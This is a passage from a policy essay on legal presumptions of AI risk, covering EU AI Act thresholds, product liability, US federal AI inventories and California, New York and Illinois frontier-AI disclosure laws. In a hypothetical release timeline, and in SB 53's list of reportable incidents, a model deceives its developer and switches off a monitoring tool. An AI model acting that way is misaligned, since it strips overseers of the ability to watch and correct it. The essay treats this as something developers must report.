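EU law also presumes risk from the amount of computing used to build a model. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations "should be presumed" to have systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU, according to a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That many operations would take 10,000 chips about 12 days if each performed a quadrillion per second nonstop.

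Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, it rejects them and the classification stands.

This is stricter than the arrangement for listed uses because the developer has to persuade someone else. The developer's arguments also have to address risk itself. A developer might show that it trained its model only to predict the weather and that the model cannot write text or code, though such a model may not count as general-purpose anyway. The developer of a capable chat model would find it much harder to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

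Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a rough proxy for danger. Better training methods can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, so a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. If the developer has new reasons, it can ask for a reassessment six months later.

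The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. Article 52 does not require it to publish the developers' arguments or its own reasons for accepting them. If a rebuttal succeeds, the public may see only that a model is missing from the list.

### Presumptions of compliance

A presumption can also spare a developer from proving that it followed the law. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements if its developer has followed a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For example, the law might require a developer to keep appropriate records, and the standard would specify which events to record and how.

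The presumption of compliance covers only what the standard covers. A developer that follows a standard on records and accuracy gets no presumption about cybersecurity. Similarly, a statement that the tutoring system conforms to a record-keeping standard would give readers no evidence that students are safe from dependence.

European standards bodies have been slow to produce the harmonised standards, and the European Union's amending regulation cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The regulation also distinguishes standards from codes of practice, which companies and others draw up with the Commission's encouragement. Codes on general-purpose models and on labelling AI-generated content do not create a presumption of conformity. Developers of general-purpose models can still rely on an adequate code to show that they comply, but signing a code has less legal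 force than meeting a harmonised standard.

Colorado's legislature used a similar design in its 2024 act on AI and discrimination. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the state's attorney general sued a developer, the court would presume that the developer had used reasonable care as long as it had met the act's other duties. These included giving deployers documentation and publishing a summary of the developer's high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. The attorney general could still rebut the presumption with evidence that the developer had been careless. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect, so the 2024 text is not a guide to current Colorado law.

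The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Congress in June 2025, would give developers immunity from some civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish and update a model card and a specification of how the model should behave, and tell professionals about the model's known limits and failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

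The bill offers a safe harbour, which is harder to overcome than Colorado's presumption. The safe harbour gives companies a strong reason to publish, but a patient with good evidence of ordinary carelessness would lose against an immune developer, even though the same evidence could have won under a rebuttable presumption.

It gives them a weaker reason to investigate. A developer cannot warn doctors of failures it does not know about, and a duty to report known failures does not by itself make it look for more. A better bargain would require the developer to list which important harms it had and had not tested for, and would withhold immunity for the untested ones.

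### Presumptions against those who withhold evidence

People harmed by an AI system often cannot prove what went wrong because the company has the records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software as well as physical goods, addresses this with a presumption. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Suppose a student develops a medically recognised psychological illness and the family sues the developer of the assistant. The case would run like this:

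1. The family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to hand over relevant evidence that it has, within limits that protect trade secrets.
3. The developer fails to do so.
4. The court presumes that the assistant was defective.
5. The developer may still rebut the presumption, but it now has to produce evidence to do so.

The family would still have to prove that the illness occurred and, in most cases, that the defect caused it. The evidence also goes to the court, so the public may never read it. The rule encourages disclosure only indirectly, by making secrecy less useful in a lawsuit.

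It also leaves a gap when harms were never measured. A developer that never studied emotional dependence can fully obey the order because it has no study to withhold. Another rule in the directive partly fills this gap. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. But the family still needs some evidence that dependence was likely, which is scarcer when the developer avoids testing.

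The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, under which courts would have presumed fault if a company disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence. They could also have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and the damage. Goicovici (2023), in *Rebuttable Presumptions of Causality and Reverberations of Evidence Disclosure*, defended the approach, arguing that the company holds most of the relevant information. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

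Two American legal scholars have since proposed a broader presumption for US courts. A court would presume that an AI system had malfunctioned if it was advanced, opaque, and used to make consequential decisions about individuals, even if the company had not disobeyed any order. The developer or vendor, whom the scholars consider best able to explain the decision, could rebut the presumption by doing so. The scholars apply the idea to discrimination cases in which a seemingly neutral hiring system rejects one group more often than another.

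Presuming that a system malfunctioned if it can't be explained is attractive for someone who has lost a job because of software that nobody will explain. But most advanced models are opaque even to their developers, so courts might have to presume malfunction in nearly every case about an important decision. A developer that could not explain how its model reached a decision would also need another way to rebut the presumption, such as showing that equally qualified applicants from each group were equally likely to get an interview. That would be better evidence than a clear explanation of the model's workings, because it bears directly on the harm.

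### Developers that presume risk voluntarily

Developers sometimes presume that their own systems are risky. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it called AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards against theft of the model and against its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that they were needed, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Two months later OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

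Treating a system as risky until shown otherwise is sensible when tests are slow and expensive, and filters can protect people in the meantime. The eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices took far longer than most developers would wait before releasing a model, and it still did not settle the question.

As companies repeat a precaution, they can start to report it as a fact. For example, the summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 presents as a finding what had been a precaution for earlier models. Developers could avoid this confusion by listing "presumed" and "found" as separate answers. They should also keep testing after they turn on the filters. They have little commercial reason to pay for a trial that would show whether the filters are needed, so readers could otherwise go for years without better evidence.

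Anthropic also does not apply the same presumption at every level. It was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 met the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, but treated the model as below it. Under the May 2025 reasoning, that uncertainty might have been enough to treat the model as above it. The difference may be justified, because the evidence against the higher capability may be stronger and the safeguards for it may cost more. But the company chooses the trigger, weighs the evidence and decides the outcome, and no outsider can overrule it.

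### What a presumption gains, and how it fails

The main benefit of presuming a system risky is that developers can no longer gain from silence. In the earlier example, with safety scores from 0 to 100 and a publishing cost of 10, nearly half the developers stayed silent when some readers assumed that a silent developer had an average score. If a regulator made everyone treat silence as a score of zero, every developer scoring above 10 would publish.

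Developers who haven't tested their systems would also get zero, which would give them a reason to test. This is the strongest argument for applying presumptions to unmeasured harms. It depends on buyers taking the label seriously and on developers being able to afford the tests.

Buyers may start to ignore a "presumed risky" label if regulators apply it too widely. At a threshold of 5%, up to 19 of every 20 labelled products may be harmless. This policy is reasonable while people act on the labels, but a school that sees the same warning on every product will start to ignore it. If the warnings then prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold from the earlier formula rises from 5% to about 34%, and many of the labels are no longer worth their cost. The label should at least distinguish "presumed risky, not tested" from "tested and found harmful", so that buyers do not ignore both.

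Developers object, correctly, that no test can prove a harm never happens, so a fair rule has to specify a rate, such as 1 in 500. Developers can meet that standard for common harms, but for rare catastrophes it may be impossible in practice. If a missed harm were 999 times as bad as a needless report, the threshold would be 0.1%. Starting from the expert's 30%, a developer would need three independent negative trials, each with a 95% chance of detecting the help, to get below it. Nobody has run such a trial in a physical laboratory. A regulator should admit that developers cannot rebut this presumption for now and specify which safeguards they must have.

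The opposite failure is a rebuttal that is too easy. Here is how some attempts to rebut the presumption about emotional dependence might fare under the rule in the first table:

| What the company offers | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service that forbid using the assistant for emotional support | Rejected | Students may do it anyway |
| A survey of 20 students, none dependent | Rejected | The true rate could be as high as about 14% |
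| A study of 2,000 students, none dependent, with a measure that catches half of all cases | Rejected | The rate could be as high as 0.3%, above 1 in 500 |
| The same study with a measure that catches every case | Accepted | The rate is probably below 0.15% |
| A limit of 20 minutes a day for each student | Presumption no longer applies | The trigger fact has gone |

The third company did serious work and came close. The regulator should publish its result, because parents would learn far more from a likely upper limit of 0.3% than from the label. The last company produced no evidence, but it limited the product, which may protect students more than a study would. If it later lifts that limit, the presumption should return.

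The tutoring company could again rely on the developer's study if its students were similar in age to those in the study and used the assistant in a similar way. Without this option, the presumption would favour large companies that can afford a study over small ones whose products may be just as safe.

The EU was wrong to delete the summary of grounds, because outsiders can catch a bad rebuttal only if they can read it. Developers that claim the exemption still have to write the full assessment, so copying a few sentences into the public form would have been very little extra work.

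## The US federal AI inventory: a presumption applied to 3,611 uses

The US government publishes more about its rebuttals than the EU plans to, so outsiders can see what happens when organisations judge their own rebuttals. Every year federal agencies list how they use AI and label the uses that could seriously affect people. The first Trump administration ordered these inventories in 2020 and Congress made them law in 2022, according to *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* by FedScoop, a government technology news site.

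### From a listed purpose to a published entry

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum known as M-25-21. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. These effects include those on people's access to jobs, housing, education, credit and government services.

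M-25-21 also lists 15 purposes for which OMB presumes a use to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and assessing asylum seekers. Suppose an agency wants software that looks for fraud in benefit applications, another purpose on the list:

1. The agency starts from the presumption that the software is high-impact.
2. An official checks whether it meets the definition. If staff stop people's payments because the software flags them, it does. If the official concludes that it does not, they send written documentation to the agency's chief AI officer.
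3. The chief AI officer can reverse that decision. OMB receives the documentation only if it asks.
4. The agency publishes an entry that labels the use high-impact, not high-impact, or presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

For a high-impact use, the agency must test the software, assess its effects, monitor it, train staff, keep humans in charge, offer appeals where appropriate and take feedback. If it fails to meet a requirement, it must stop using the software unless the chief AI officer waives that requirement. None of these duties apply if the agency rebuts the presumption that the use is high-impact.

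The presumption is flawed because checking whether it applies is no easier than checking whether a use is high-impact. OMB introduces its list as covering AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", which is what an official would dispute in a rebuttal. An agency can therefore decide that the presumption never applied and label the use "not high-impact" without recording a rebuttal.

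### What changed between 2024 and 2025

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10 that Shalanda Young wrote when she was OMB's director.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the chief AI officer | An "appropriate agency official" |
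| Evidence needed | A documented risk assessment of the specific system and its context | Written documentation |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days, with supporting evidence | On request |
| Later review | The agency recertifies each rebuttal every year | The chief AI officer may revisit it |
| What the public sees | A summary of each rebuttal and its justification | The same |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
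| Telling people about adverse decisions | Required for rights-impacting uses | Not among the required practices |

The 2025 memorandum made the presumption much easier to rebut. A more junior official can now make the decision, with less evidence and no automatic report to OMB.

The definition changed less. Young had also told agencies to consider whether an output was "a principal basis" for a decision. However, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the 2024 inventory as covering uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Officials who worked from that phrase would have included more uses.

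### The form

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 fields that may apply to any use:

- **Identity:** an ID number, the name of the use, the agency, the bureau, a contact address, and whether to withhold the entry from the public.
- **Status:** the stage of development, the high-impact label, the topic, the type of AI and the start date.
- **Purpose:** the problem, the expected benefits and the system's outputs.
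- **Origin:** who built the system, whether it has a security authorisation, whether it includes custom code, and a link to any open-source code.
- **Data:** what data the agency used, a link to any public dataset, whether personal information is involved, a link to any privacy assessment, and which demographic variables the model uses.

Nine more fields cover potential harms and safeguards. Agencies must complete these only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

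None of the 32 fields is for recording why an official rebutted the presumption. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of the reasons, but the 2025 guidance has instructions and a deadline only for waivers. Several agencies gave reasons in their inventories anyway.

The inventory excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. It also excludes most basic and applied research, unless the aim is to develop a tool for the agency or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. Agencies can report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and writing code, in a shared list instead of separate entries, as long as none is high-impact.

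An agency may withhold all or part of an entry if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. It cannot withhold information to avoid embarrassment, to hide inefficiency, or because the public never sees the system. A partly withheld entry can still be useful. For example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) lists four uses of facial recognition for investigations, but gives the vendor as "Law Enforcement Sensitive".

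### The 2025 results

OMB published the combined inventory as a data file. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from that file, lists 3,611 uses, of which 445 are high-impact. Agencies rebutted the presumption that a use is high-impact in another 110 cases. If all 445 high-impact uses were on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, agencies rebutted the presumption about 20% of the time. The rate is higher if some of them were not on the list.

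| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Many of the 3,611 uses are not in operation. Agencies reported 1,040 as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as still in development or procurement, and 314 as retired. The remaining 338 are in none of these groups.

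Published growth rates differ because they start from different counts for 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105% from an early count of 1,757. Brookings reports 69%, which is consistent with starting from the 2,133 uses in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* after late submissions. That version covers 41 agencies and 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, up from 37 and 227 in MeriTalk's report on the first edition.

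Counts of agencies for 2025 also differ. Brookings and AI Analytics count 41, while GovExec counts 56 "submitting agencies" without explaining which agencies these are. Agencies that use no AI must notify OMB, so the larger number may include some of them.

Even 69% overstates how fast the government adopted AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and an agency spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA had started to include research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, growth would have been about 51%, and some of that probably also came from better reporting.

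### Most safeguard fields are blank, but many were optional

About 71% of the 445 high-impact entries are blank for each of eight safeguards, such as testing and independent review. AI Analytics records these blanks as "not stated" rather than "no", since an agency may have done the work without reporting it. The 71% figure is also misleading as a measure of compliance, because agencies did not have to answer for pilots or for systems still in development.

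The share of blanks among deployed high-impact uses is the fairer figure. The published tables don't include it, but readers can estimate it for the question about appeals, which agencies answered for 128 entries and left blank for 317.

Veterans Affairs accounts for most of the blanks. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the department added safeguard sections to its own inventory around the 3 April 2026 deadline. By then it had moved four deployed high-impact uses back to development or retired them, leaving 90. OMB's file cannot include answers for all 90, because at least 94 of its 128 answers came from other agencies. If the file has no safeguard answers from Veterans Affairs, its 215 blanks consist of 94 deployed uses and 121 others.

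That leaves 102 blanks from other agencies. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* gives the stage of 115 high-impact entries, which shows that at least five of the 102 blanks were for deployed uses and at least 13 were not. In total, between 99 and 183 deployed uses therefore had a blank. If practically all 128 answers were for deployed uses, **between about 44% and 59% of deployed uses had a blank**.

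With the later answers from Veterans Affairs, and no other changes, the share would fall to between 2% and 29%. The range is wide because it is unclear what stage most of the other agencies' blank entries are at.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. This is consistent with the estimate, since a use can have an answer about appeals and still lack another required item.

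The answers agencies did give are at least as worrying as the blanks. Agencies answered the question about appeals for 128 entries. They reported an established process for only 16 and one in progress for 78. For the other 34, they said that an appeal process did not apply or that the law ruled it out. Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, has two entries because two parts of Homeland Security use it. ICE reported that an appeal process was in progress, while Customs and Border Protection answered "not applicable".

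Agents had used Mobile Fortify since May 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January 2026 ICE had still not finished its impact assessment or set up an appeal process. OMB's deadline was in April, so ICE had not yet broken the rules, but people were already subject to the system without those protections.

### Two high-impact uses at the health department

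The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, more than any other agency, but labelled only two high-impact. One would verify the identity of adults who want to care for unaccompanied migrant children. The other checks identities for the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. The department listed both as pre-deployment, although it also wrote in the second entry that a contractor began using the tool in 2024.

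The department had labelled four uses rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. None of them has the high-impact label now, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*:

- **Family separation records.** A system from the software company Palantir extracts information about the parents of separated children from notices sent by border officials. The department rebutted the presumption because the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices", and its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions.
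- **Concerns about children's safety.** In 2024 a tool was to process reports about children released from the department's care and recommend which to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025, under a different title, mentions extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but not setting priorities. The department used almost the same rebuttal.
- **Scholarship essays.** A planned tool would read applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". The department did not even record it as presumed high-impact.
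- **Eligible workplaces.** Another planned tool would review documents to determine where scholarship recipients can work. The department did not record a presumption for this one either.

The published rebuttals are a sentence or two long. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, questioned whether they reflected a faithful reading of the definition or an opportunistic one meant to avoid safeguards. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

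The department's reading is defensible. In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. If a caseworker reads the whole notice and uses the software only to find a name faster, the caseworker's reading is the main basis for the decision. Removing the label may also be correct if the tool for safety reports really no longer sets priorities.

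Some agencies also applied the "high-impact" label too broadly. The Justice Department gave it to a screen reader for people with impaired vision. The Energy Department gave it to Microsoft's Copilot office assistant at one laboratory, then removed the label in April 2026. Neither tool seems to need the label unless staff used it for something more consequential than described.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories. Of those labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, agencies kept 175 in the stricter category and downgraded 32, citing "principal basis" for more than half of the downgrades. They also moved eight other uses into the stricter category for the first time. Agencies as a whole therefore did not use the new rules to remove large numbers of uses from that category, though Brookings could not match every entry.

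The critics' best argument is that a tool can shape a decision without making it. If the Palantir system misses a parent's details and no one rereads the original notice, staff may act on an incomplete record. Whether this happens depends on how often the tool makes mistakes and how often staff check its output, and the published rebuttal gives neither figure.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. Friedler considers "Is it part of the decision-making process?" an easier test. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover spell checkers and search tools, so it would need an exception for trivial uses.

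The change to the scholarship tool is the hardest of the four to defend. If staff never read the essays the tool scores lowest, its score is practically the whole basis for rejecting those applicants. The department could still change the label before using the tool.

### Downgrades at Homeland Security

Homeland Security relied on rebuttals more heavily than the health department. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The second group included ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers find people. The department reasoned that the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions. Even if an address doesn't determine whether officers arrest someone, a wrong one could send them to a stranger's home.

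The Department of Homeland Security revised its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a tool that verifies travellers' identities, given no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Those answers had described an established appeal process, and readers of the new entry cannot tell whether travellers can still appeal.

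ICE also moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, again without giving a reason, and removed the answers about its safeguards. The tool kept its high-impact label, but pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration.

The revision also made some entries more informative. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE retired a system it had used since 2019 to score migrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The deadline may have contributed, but ICE gave no reason.

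### The August 2026 memo on hiring

OMB's list of presumed purposes includes decisions about federal jobs. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies on how to apply the presumption. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, argues that agencies may be harming the quality and speed of hiring by not adopting AI. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, considers four kinds of use generally not high-impact:

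- drafting job announcements and related material, such as interview questions
- helping officials evaluate applicants, including by screening résumés
- checking that files are complete before a job offer
- analysing completed hiring as a whole

The second kind matters most to applicants. Kupor accepts that OMB's presumption covers résumé screening, but considers the presumption rebutted if an official reviews the full application, reaches an independent conclusion and justifies it from the documents. If officials in practice accept the AI's recommendations without checking the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

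This is a better test than the short rebuttals in the inventory because it depends on what officials do, but it is also demanding. Suppose an AI tool recommends rejecting 400 applicants and an official needs five minutes to read each application. A full review would take more than 33 hours, so the tool would save much less time than the agency hoped, but the tool is high-impact if the official skips that review.

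Kupor applies similar reasoning even to tools that score or rank applicants, which seems too generous. An official who has already seen a score may struggle to reach an independent view, and a written justification would not show how much the score influenced that view. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but said that AI summaries and recommendations would probably have a large effect on who gets a job.

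The memo is guidance, and agencies make their own decisions. They must document each rebuttal, but the evidence that an official really reviewed the applications stays in the hiring files and does not appear in the public inventory that applicants can read.

### Agencies as judges of their own rebuttals

An agency that accepts the high-impact label has to do months of work and answer nine extra questions once the system is in full use, while one that rebuts it can publish two sentences instead. The agency makes this choice itself, without needing OMB's approval. A low number of high-impact uses is therefore weak evidence that an agency's AI is low-risk.

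The presumption still has some value. Without the separate label for rebutted uses, the 110 cases would be hidden among more than 3,000 others, and journalists would have found it harder to ask about ELITE's classification. Agencies also kept the high-impact label on hundreds of uses, even though rebutting it would have been less work. Some officials evidently apply the definition in good faith, but readers cannot reliably tell from the inventory which ones do.

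OMB could fix much of this while leaving the decision to agencies. It could add a compulsory field for the reason and require agencies to publish the full written determination, redacted where necessary. For tools that sort or score people, agencies should state in the determination how often officials reach a different conclusion from the AI and whether anyone reviews the cases it ranks lowest. Agencies should also have to keep earlier labels and safeguard answers visible after a downgrade, so that the traveller looking up the identity tool could still learn that an appeal process had existed.

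## Laws that require publication: who must disclose what, when, and with what left out

Congress required federal agencies to publish their AI inventories. AI companies began writing model cards voluntarily, and most cards are still voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, made some of this reporting compulsory for the most capable models. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the EU's AI Act has applied to many of the same developers since August 2025.

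The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the California law "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law.

This table compares the four sets of rules. Most of it comes from a comparison that METR updated in July 2026, and the EU fine comes from Article 101 of the AI Act.

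| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Over 10^25, with exceptions |
| Revenue needed for full duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
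| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Similar | Similar | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the California and EU rules are binding in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have been signed but are not yet binding. New York's governor signed the final text on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

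### Who has to publish

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 116 days to perform that many operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

When smaller frontier developers release a model, they have to publish only their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They do not have to publish test results. A start-up whose revenue grows from $100 million in 2026 to $1 billion in 2027 would keep these lighter duties until January 2028.

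Deployers are mostly exempt. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The tutoring company would therefore have nothing to publish under that law, although it knows the most about how students use the assistant.

The EU's rules cover more models and one more kind of harm. The Code of Practice, which spells out the AI Act's duties, covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

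### One model release under California's law

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant had $2 billion in revenue in 2025 and trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The year might go like this:

1. In January the developer starts training the model. It must already have published a framework on ten subjects, including the capabilities it considers dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It decides what to promise, but it then has to keep those promises.
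2. In May it loosens one of its capability thresholds. It has 30 days to publish the new framework and justify the change.
3. In July its staff start using the model internally. Any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use goes into a confidential summary for California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.
4. On 1 September it releases the model and publishes a transparency report. Besides the basic facts, the report summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. A system card with this information is enough.
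5. On 10 October staff discover that the model deceived them during ordinary work and switched off a monitoring tool, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has until 25 October to report this to the Office of Emergency Services. If it had discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
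6. In 2027 the Office includes the incident, without the company's name, in an annual report to the Legislature and the governor.

Only one of the assistant's three harms comes up in this process, because insults and emotional dependence are not catastrophic risks under SB 53, however many students they affect. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

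The developer could reveal little even about weapons. SB 53 requires it to summarise the result of its 40-person trial, but not to say how many people took part. If its framework had not called for a trial, it could leave weapons out, because SB 53 does not require developers to list what they did not test.

### What the public sees and what only officials see

California requires developers to publish their frameworks and release reports, while incident reports and assessments of internal use go only to officials. The EU divides information by level of detail rather than by subject. Under the Code, a developer sends the European AI Office its framework and a report on each model. The report covers the model's architecture and capabilities, the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The developer must publish summaries of these documents only if and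 insofar as the summaries are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

European officials may therefore learn much more about a model than Californian officials do, even though the AI Act guarantees the public less information about it than SB 53 does. Article 53 of the AI Act does require a public summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model, which SB 53 does not. But the EU's public database will not provide the missing information about risk tests, because it covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

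From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Operating without one, or submitting false information, can cost a developer $1,000 a day. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit and a published summary of the findings.

The California Legislature kept incident reports confidential because releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality makes sense while a company is still repairing a weakness, but it makes much less sense a year later. SB 53 sets no date for making the reports public. It could have required publication of a redacted version, say, 90 days after the developer fixed the problem.

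### When the clock starts

How much stricter a 72-hour deadline is than a 15-day one depends on when each starts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which New York's governor described the state's 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

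Suppose that on 3 June a company's engineers have good grounds to believe an incident has occurred, and a company committee confirms it on 30 June. The Illinois report is due on 6 June. California's is due on 18 June if 3 June counts as the date of discovery. New York's is not due until 3 July, based on the governor's wording. The Illinois rule is better because New York's allows a company to delay its report by investigating slowly.

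The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

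The first three all require actual harm, so a developer whose weights are stolen does not have to report the theft unless someone gets hurt, whereas the Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights. Anthropic went eleven months without bioweapon filters on its feedback platforms, and it probably would not have to report that in California either, since there is no sign that the lapse led to any injury.

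The Code also covers serious harm to a person's health, which must be reported within 15 days. A psychological illness caused by the assistant could qualify under the Code, but almost certainly would not in California. The Code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report that includes the root cause within 60 days of its resolution. California requires only the first report, which can be short, and updates are optional.

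### Redactions and omissions

SB 53 lets developers decide which passages they need to redact, without an official's approval. New York's original bill would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In the final version, a new office in the state's financial services department receives the developers' reports.

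A developer has to explain why it blacked out the result of a trial, but it doesn't have to explain leaving the trial out of a summary. The attorney general could argue that the omission made the summary misleading, but would first have to find out about the trial.

Developers have good reasons to withhold details that would help attackers or rivals. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports on xAI's challenge to a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

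That argument is more convincing for datasets than for the results of risk tests. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that 40 people took part in a trial and that 5 of the 20 with the assistant finished, but readers need those figures to judge whether the trial could have detected an effect. The same goes for the failure counts and detection rates in Kaur's reporting template. Legislators could list a few such figures that developers may never redact or omit, while still letting developers withhold prompts, laboratory methods and safeguard details.

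### Penalties for false or missing statements

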